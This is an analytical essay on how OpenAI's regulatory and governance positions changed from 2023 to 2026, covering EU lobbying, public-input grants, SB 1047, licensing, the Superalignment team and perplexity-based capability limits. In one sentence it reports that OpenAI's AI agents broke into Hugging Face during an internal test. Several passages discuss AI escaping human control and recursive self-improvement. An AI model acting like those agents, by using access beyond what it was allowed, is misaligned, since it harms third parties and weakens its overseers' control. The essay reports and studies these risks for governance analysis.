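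### The white paper of September 2022

OpenAI had been making its case in Brussels for almost a year. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published on 20 June, described Commission records that TIME had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and said they were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. A Commission source said the employees did not explain "what good regulation should look like". OpenAI gave its view that September in a seven-page white paper, arguing mainly that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although customers might put it to high-risk uses.

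| Draft provision | OpenAI's objection | What OpenAI proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of general-purpose systems escape the high-risk duties if they forbid high-risk uses, unless they have reason to expect misuse | It rewards companies for not looking for misuse | Exempt companies that forbid high-risk uses, assess misuse periodically and take reasonable steps against it |
| Systems that write text people could mistake for human work are high-risk | It would cover GPT-3 and might cover the image generator DALL·E | Rely on the Act's separate duty to disclose AI-generated content |
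| A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment | It would delay safety fixes | Exempt safety changes, and reverse them if they turn out to do harm |
| Many uses in education and employment are high-risk | It would cover drafting job advertisements or exam questions | Cover only systems that make or materially affect decisions about people |

The first objection is a good one, because under the draft a company that studied how people might abuse its model could lose its exemption, while one that never looked would keep it. OpenAI proposed wording that removed this incentive but did not specify who would check the company's assessments. Elsewhere in the white paper, OpenAI accepted strict rules. It agreed that a system making hiring decisions should be classed as high-risk, and it wanted the EU to be able to add newly discovered high-risk uses to the list quickly and to remove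 uses that proved safe.

OpenAI got much of what it wanted in the version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023, which still had to go through final negotiations. The text no longer suggested that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. It gave makers of "foundation models" (powerful models trained on large amounts of data) a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks, preventing illegal content and disclosing copyrighted training material. It also dropped the provision on human-seeming text and added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions.

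It is hard to tell how much of this was OpenAI's doing, because more powerful lobbies wanted similar things. Microsoft and Google argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply a model to a high-risk use. In the same month as the white paper, a group of trade associations urged the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act (BSA, *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, 2022). The US government warned in October that the duties would be burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet, partly because suppliers may not see how customers use their systems, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). OpenAI was poorly placed to make that last argument, because it had boasted in its white paper that offering GPT-3 through its own servers let it review new customers and stop repeated abuse.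 On the other side, experts urged the EU to treat general-purpose AI as a serious risk (Hendrix, *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, 2023).

Two specialists who read the white paper for TIME criticized it harshly. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said OpenAI had used talk of public benefit to mask a financial interest in weaker rules. Daniel Leufer of Access Now summarized its message as "trust us to self-regulate". He said OpenAI asks politicians for regulation and boasts of its safety work, but refuses when someone proposes to make that work the legal minimum. OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers, that the Act had changed a lot since then, and that it supported the EU's goals. A spokesperson added that the company had backed the new category for foundation models.

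Leufer's charge is somewhat too strong. OpenAI did offer to have two of its practices, assessing misuse and acting against it, written into the law, but in exchange for an exemption from stricter duties.

### Does the lobbying contradict the post?

The white paper and the superintelligence post appear consistent, since the post exempted systems below a threshold and GPT-3 was far below any the founders had in mind. A company could sincerely believe that chatbots need only light rules but that superintelligence requires inspectors. Altman's objection in London also fits this view, because he was defending GPT-4, and he had told the Senate that he did not intend to require a license for it.

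OpenAI's other statements are harder to reconcile with the lobbying. Altman's February call for audits before release and the company's April call for mandatory safety evaluations were not limited to superintelligence. High-risk status would have been a clumsy way to get such evaluations, and OpenAI had reasonable objections to the details, but its white paper did not propose outside audits of general-purpose models instead.

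The exemption also meant that OpenAI's position put little burden on the company. It was requesting rules for systems that did not yet exist, which would have required a new authority, while resisting rules in a bill that was close to passage and would have applied to products it was already selling. The requests may still have been sincere, but they are weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a burdensome rule.

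### Ten grants of $100,000

On 25 May, the day after Altman's remark in London, OpenAI's nonprofit announced the experiments in public input that the post had promised. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would design and test a democratic process for deciding how AI systems should behave, within the limits of the law. OpenAI defined this as a process in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and reaches a decision transparently. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants, publish a report by 20 October and release its code for anyone to use.

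OpenAI suggested questions such as when an assistant should give medical or legal advice, whether it should offer emotional support, and how varied the people should look when a user asks for a picture of "a CEO". Teams could also write their own. OpenAI kept its suggestions to questions about a model's behavior because it could test a changed model against the original. It acknowledged that the public might also deliberate on economic effects and how benefits are shared.

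In the announcement, OpenAI called the grants a step toward democratic processes for overseeing AGI "and, ultimately, superintelligence", and thanked Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who wrote the post. Along with the shared vocabulary and the promise in the post, this is good evidence that OpenAI planned the post and the grants together. Any evidence connecting either of them to the tour is weaker.

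The grants provided only limited public oversight, though. The results were not binding on OpenAI, "at least for now", and the company wrote that the answers mattered less than progress on the methods. It also described the program as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute. The suggested questions did not include whether to train a more powerful system, how fast to proceed or when to release it, although the post had said the public should have strong oversight of those decisions.

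### From the grants to the Model Spec

Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries responded, and OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported the results in January 2024. One of the ten funded teams, Collective Dialogues, had an AI system draft policy clauses from participants' discussions, followed by human steps such as expert editing and a final vote. Among American participants, every guideline it produced had more than 72% support from Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, including guidelines on vaccine information. A clause calling for regular updates to the policy had 85% support on average. But every session included a few people who thought it wrong to restrict an assistant's answers at all, and majority voting left them with rules they strongly opposed.

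Another team, Inclusive.AI, tested voting methods. It gave participants tokens to spread over many statements, so they could put more on the ones they cared about. People judged a method fairer and more democratic when it showed how strongly voters felt and gave everyone an equal say.

The teams also ran into problems that would make it harder to reach the kind of worldwide decision the founders had imagined. Many found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most had serious trouble reaching people with poor internet access. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organization, found that speech recognition tools worked poorly for Tagalog and other Philippine languages.

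OpenAI then formed a "Collective Alignment" team to bring public input into its models. The team worked on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document, first issued in 2024, on how its models should behave. In February 2025 OpenAI mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. That August, its *Collective alignment* (2025) described a survey of about the same size in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four answers to prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the choices. An OpenAI model ranked the same answers by its reading of the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time.

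That figure is probably slightly too favorable to the Spec. OpenAI chose the prompts, generated the answers and used its own model as the judge, and it noted that the model's earlier training on human preferences had likely influenced its judgments. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

The disagreements show more clearly how much influence the public had. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI refused the first because of the risk of mass manipulation and postponed the second. The refusal may well have been right, since participants had judged single answers without considering the effect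 of millions of people using the same tool. Still, OpenAI's internal reviewers made the decisions, and the company did not take its final proposals back to the participants.

In January 2026 researchers at the company publicly released the survey's data. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists about 15,000 criteria that participants wrote or rated for 986 prompts. The researchers tested whether scores based on these criteria predict which answers people prefer. Across 982 participants and 140 prompts, people chose the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking more accurately, matching it in about three in four comparisons.

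In March 2026 OpenAI said that public feedback, including "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs", had led to many changes in the Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any OpenAI employee may propose a change and that staff from across the company approve the final text. In its 2025 account of the survey, OpenAI wrote that it was less likely to adopt a proposed change the higher the rule stood in the Spec's hierarchy, so public input has the least effect on the rules that users and developers cannot override.

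## What OpenAI asked of governments from July 2023 to December 2026

OpenAI's founders had suggested in May 2023 that companies begin by voluntarily adopting rules an international agency might one day impose. On 21 July, OpenAI and six other companies, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, made voluntary promises of that kind at the White House. They promised to let both outsiders and their own staff test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to protect the models from theft, to share information about risks and to publish what each model could and could not do. The promises carried no penalties and would lapse once regulation covered the same issues. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any on the market, so they did not cover GPT-4. The licensing Altman described to the Senate would not have covered it either.

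### Audits and the California bill

A year later, California legislators tried to make some of these promises legally binding. Senate Bill 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The bill did not require a license.

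OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in a letter to its author, state senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August 2024. Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever its offices were, and that Kwon had not criticized any of its provisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

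Kwon's preference for federal rules is consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency in his 2023 testimony. Eight days after the letter, OpenAI also agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, test its major models before release. But that agreement was voluntary, and Congress was not about to pass anything similar, so the alternative to California's audits was no required audits at all. OpenAI also could not easily object on behalf of small companies, since few of them spend $100 million on a training run. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and was opposing it now that it had actually been proposed, a charge that is hard to answer where audits are concerned.

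By October 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning an American industry body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. It would support independent evaluators working inside the companies and help set up incident reporting, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). The companies disagreed about whether the body should test models itself or leave testing to others. In 2023 Altman had wanted auditors who belonged to neither the developer nor the regulator. Evaluators who depend on a body founded by the developers would be less independent than those auditors, unless someone else pays them and decides what they may see.

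### Licensing becomes "disastrous"

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. It asked the federal government to shield AI companies from the hundreds of bills then before state legislatures, and offered a voluntary partnership in return. Kwon had argued that the federal government should regulate AI instead of California, but OpenAI now wanted it to keep the states from regulating while leaving federal oversight optional.

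Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. Two years earlier, he had told Senator Kennedy that his first rule would be to create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". This time Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, asked how harmful a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would be to America's chances in the AI race, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous".

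Cruz's wording encouraged that answer, and Altman could have opposed prior approval for chatbots while still favoring it for superintelligence. But he did not draw that distinction, which had been central to his 2023 position. He asked for a single, light federal framework and said it was hard to imagine complying with fifty sets of rules. In its March submission, OpenAI had given competition with China as the other main reason, arguing that burdensome state laws would help Chinese developers. Neither reason fully explains the change, because a federal license would also have avoided the fifty sets of rules, and in 2023 Altman had expected American control of the chip supply to get other countries to cooperate.

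In November 2025, OpenAI again distinguished current AI from superintelligence. It argued that AI at about the current level should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens" and no "50-state patchwork". "Governance of superintelligence" had taken a similar position in 2023, warning against applying the same standards to technology "far below this bar", in a passage quoted by The Decoder. But OpenAI had since changed its position on how to regulate systems above the bar, at least on licenses.

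OpenAI's position changed again within a year. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) reported the change on 11 September 2026, a week after the release of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had delayed over cybersecurity concerns. Binding rules need not include a license, since a law can require tests or incident reports without requiring permission. Twelve days later, Altman came closer to the 2023 request when he told the UN Security Council that companies should not train models without a strong case that the models will stay under human control. This would amount to a license to train if a government judged that case.

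The risk Altman discussed in May 2025 was still largely hypothetical, but developments at OpenAI had since given the company a reason to reconsider. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, named two. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. There was also early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability under OpenAI's safety framework.

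### The Superalignment team

OpenAI could begin research on keeping a superintelligence safe without any government, unlike the other needs in the 2023 post. On 5 July 2023 it announced a team for this research, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They explained in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that existing training methods rely on people to judge a model's answers, and that people will not be able to judge the work of a system much smarter than they are.

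OpenAI planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then run it on vast amounts of compute. To do this, it would use AI to help people evaluate other AI, and study whether good behavior carries over to tasks that nobody can check. It would automate the search for bad behavior and for problems inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI set a goal of four years and promised 20% of the compute it had already secured.

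OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quoted Leike's complaint that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the promised compute. One of them said that OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year or almost nothing until the fourth year. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so it would have shrunk as a share of the total with every new data center.

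This was the easiest of the 2023 proposals to carry out because it did not depend on rivals, Congress or foreign governments. The failure to carry it out is therefore evidence against relying on companies to take the first steps voluntarily.

OpenAI kept the plan after the team ended. In September 2026 its first listed goal was "building an automated AI researcher" and working with it on the alignment problem. The new researcher would speed up AI development as well as safety work, and OpenAI said it was looking for ways to keep people in the "self-improvement loop". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that month that models would soon be able to improve themselves without human intervention. He called for "extreme caution" and said he expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

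### The international authority returns

Altman supported an international authority for longer than he supported licensing. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI. OpenAI called for a global body that June and published a more detailed proposal on 21 September, the Monday of the UN General Assembly's high-level week.

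In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI asked the United States to lead. The company wanted a mechanism to make national and international standards for frontier AI compatible, along with common measurements and common procedures for reporting incidents. The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026) reported that the standards would also cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities.

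Two days later Altman addressed the Security Council at a meeting called by France, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He said no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether 10% or 0.1%. His main fears were that AI would take control of the future away from people or give a small group too much power. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reported that Altman wanted common standards for testing and human oversight so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. Altman also said the standards should not lock in the established companies, the same concern behind the exemption in the 2023 post.

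OpenAI asked less of governments in the September proposals than in the 2023 post. In the post, the founders imagined an authority that could inspect a system and restrict its deployment. Shared standards give governments a common way to judge a system, but each government still decides whether to act and can ignore a result it does not like. That freedom may make the standards easier to agree on.

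Even this looked difficult. ABC News (2026) reported the two companies' appeals alongside President Trump's rejection of a global approach in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*. Ruberry (2026) noted in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* that Washington was making tentative contact with China, including over a possible hotline. A US-led coalition would not obviously help with that, because China would have to accept standards that its main competitor had taken the lead in writing.

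In private, Altman still preferred the stronger version. In mid-October he described three possible outcomes to OpenAI's staff, according to two people familiar with the meeting, cited in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The first was an international body like the IAEA that would enforce safety standards. He called the second the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Under it, the leading laboratories would merge or pool their work in an institution modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and supply new models to the participating countries.

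Altman named the third plan after Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist. Under it, the first company to reach recursive self-improvement would use its economic power to deprive everyone else of computing power, which Altman called melting their GPUs (the chips that run AI). According to Long Yue of Wallstreetcn, Altman said this was obviously bad and he included it only for completeness. Some employees took it as a dig at Anthropic. Yudkowsky had not recommended the plan either. Huxiu points out that in 2022 he used burning all GPUs as an example of how drastic an action would have to be to stop others from building dangerous AI.

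In the 2023 post, a joint project and an inspectorate were parts of the same scheme. By October 2026 Altman presented them as alternatives and said OpenAI would have to decide within a year which one to push for. He also told staff that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind competitors while it waited for companies and governments to coordinate. Three weeks earlier he had told the Security Council that being in a race was no reason for rash decisions, and that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. OpenAI could hold to both statements if its pauses were short, but it could accept a long delay only if its rivals were delayed too. A long delay therefore depended on an international agreement that Altman had not yet decided how to pursue.

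### A limit on how smart AI may become

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. In 2023 they had argued that stopping the technology would be risky and probably unworkable. They still thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but now accepted in principle that there was a level at which developers should stop.

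Altman and Brockman proposed two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. They did not think alignment alone would be enough, because even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

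They used perplexity as the measure, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier. A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among eight equally likely fragments. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on intelligence would be set as a minimum perplexity.

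Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge body of text. If so, prediction quality is a better guide to progress than tests for particular skills. He published OpenAI's scores, even though they would show competitors where the company stood.

The founders had proposed a yearly limit on capability growth without an agreed way to measure it, and perplexity is a serious candidate. A researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but considered it much better than compute, because much recent progress seemed to come from using compute more efficiently. Mowshowitz (2026) quoted this comment in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and also welcomed perplexity as one measure among several.

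Perplexity has its own problems as a legal limit. A model's score depends on the text used to test it, so regulators would need a shared sample that no developer had trained on. They would also have to correct for differences in how models divide text into fragments. The score describes the model before its developer adds tools or further training, both of which can make the model more dangerous without changing that score. The hardest problem is the phrase "relative to people". People do not think by predicting fragments of text, so no value of perplexity marks the human level, and someone would have to work out what a given score means for human control.

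| | Growth limit, May 2023 | Capability limit, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | How much frontier capability grows in a year | How far superintelligence exceeds people |
| When developers may go further | As each year passes | When they have shown sufficient safeguards |
| Measure | None | Perplexity, as a suggestion |
| First limit | No number | No number; it should depend on whether people can still monitor the models |
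| Enforcer | A new organization | None named |

The 2023 limit would let progress continue at up to a fixed rate whether or not safety research kept up. The 2026 limit could stop progress for years if nobody found adequate safeguards, or allow a sudden jump if someone did. The 2026 limit is therefore better for preventing a loss of control, provided that someone honest and competent judges the safeguards.

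Altman and Brockman did not say who that would be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observed that they also did not say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Downes is right about its present effect, because a limit without a number would not require any developer to change anything, but the same was true of every compute threshold before someone chose a figure.

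Another difficulty concerns the second principle. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published the same day but not written as a reply, discusses a system in which companies must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover argues that checking only at deployment is too late. OpenAI's principle partly avoids this objection because it applies to progress past a threshold, and not only to release. His other objection applies fully to OpenAI's principle. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe, so under commercial pressure auditors may approve weak arguments, and companies would then carry on with official approval.

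Landymore (2026) remarked in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman was well placed to act on his own concern. OpenAI's answer was that a cautious company falls behind unless its competitors follow the same rules, and that its pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". On the same day, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are short, but they are specific enough for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic keeps to them. Amodei (2026) presented them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* alongside proposed principles for legislation.

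### What the law required by December 2026

No US federal law required a license to train or release a frontier model. The Information reported in October that the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing the developers of superintelligence.

Anthropic had sent members of Congress a draft bill. According to Long Yue, it would require developers to undergo at least two independent safety assessments a year and let the Commerce Department stop the training or use of a model that might cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The license Altman requested in 2023 would instead have required developers to get permission first. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected that rules of this kind would overburden newer developers and lead to regulatory capture, a complaint Altman had also faced in 2023.

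The European Union's AI Act does not require a license either. Developers must notify the European Commission when a model passes a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. China comes closer to requiring a license. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. But these rules apply to public services and mostly concern the content the systems may generate, a subject the founders had wanted to leave to individual countries. The rules do not require a Chinese developer to get a license to train a more powerful model in its laboratory.

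### The ten-year forecast

The founders had justified all these requests by forecasting that AI could conceivably outperform experts in most domains, and match the output of a giant corporation, by May 2033. The most striking evidence for this forecast so far comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Outside experts had not yet verified the result when Stanciuc reported it that month. Landymore described the upheaval among mathematicians over an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics.

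Mathematics is only one domain, and it suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. The part about corporations is harder to test, since the founders did not say how to measure the output, and a forecast of what could "conceivably" happen can't strictly be proven wrong. But they were right to treat the matter as urgent, and if Pachocki is right that models will soon improve themselves, ten years may prove to be a cautious estimate.
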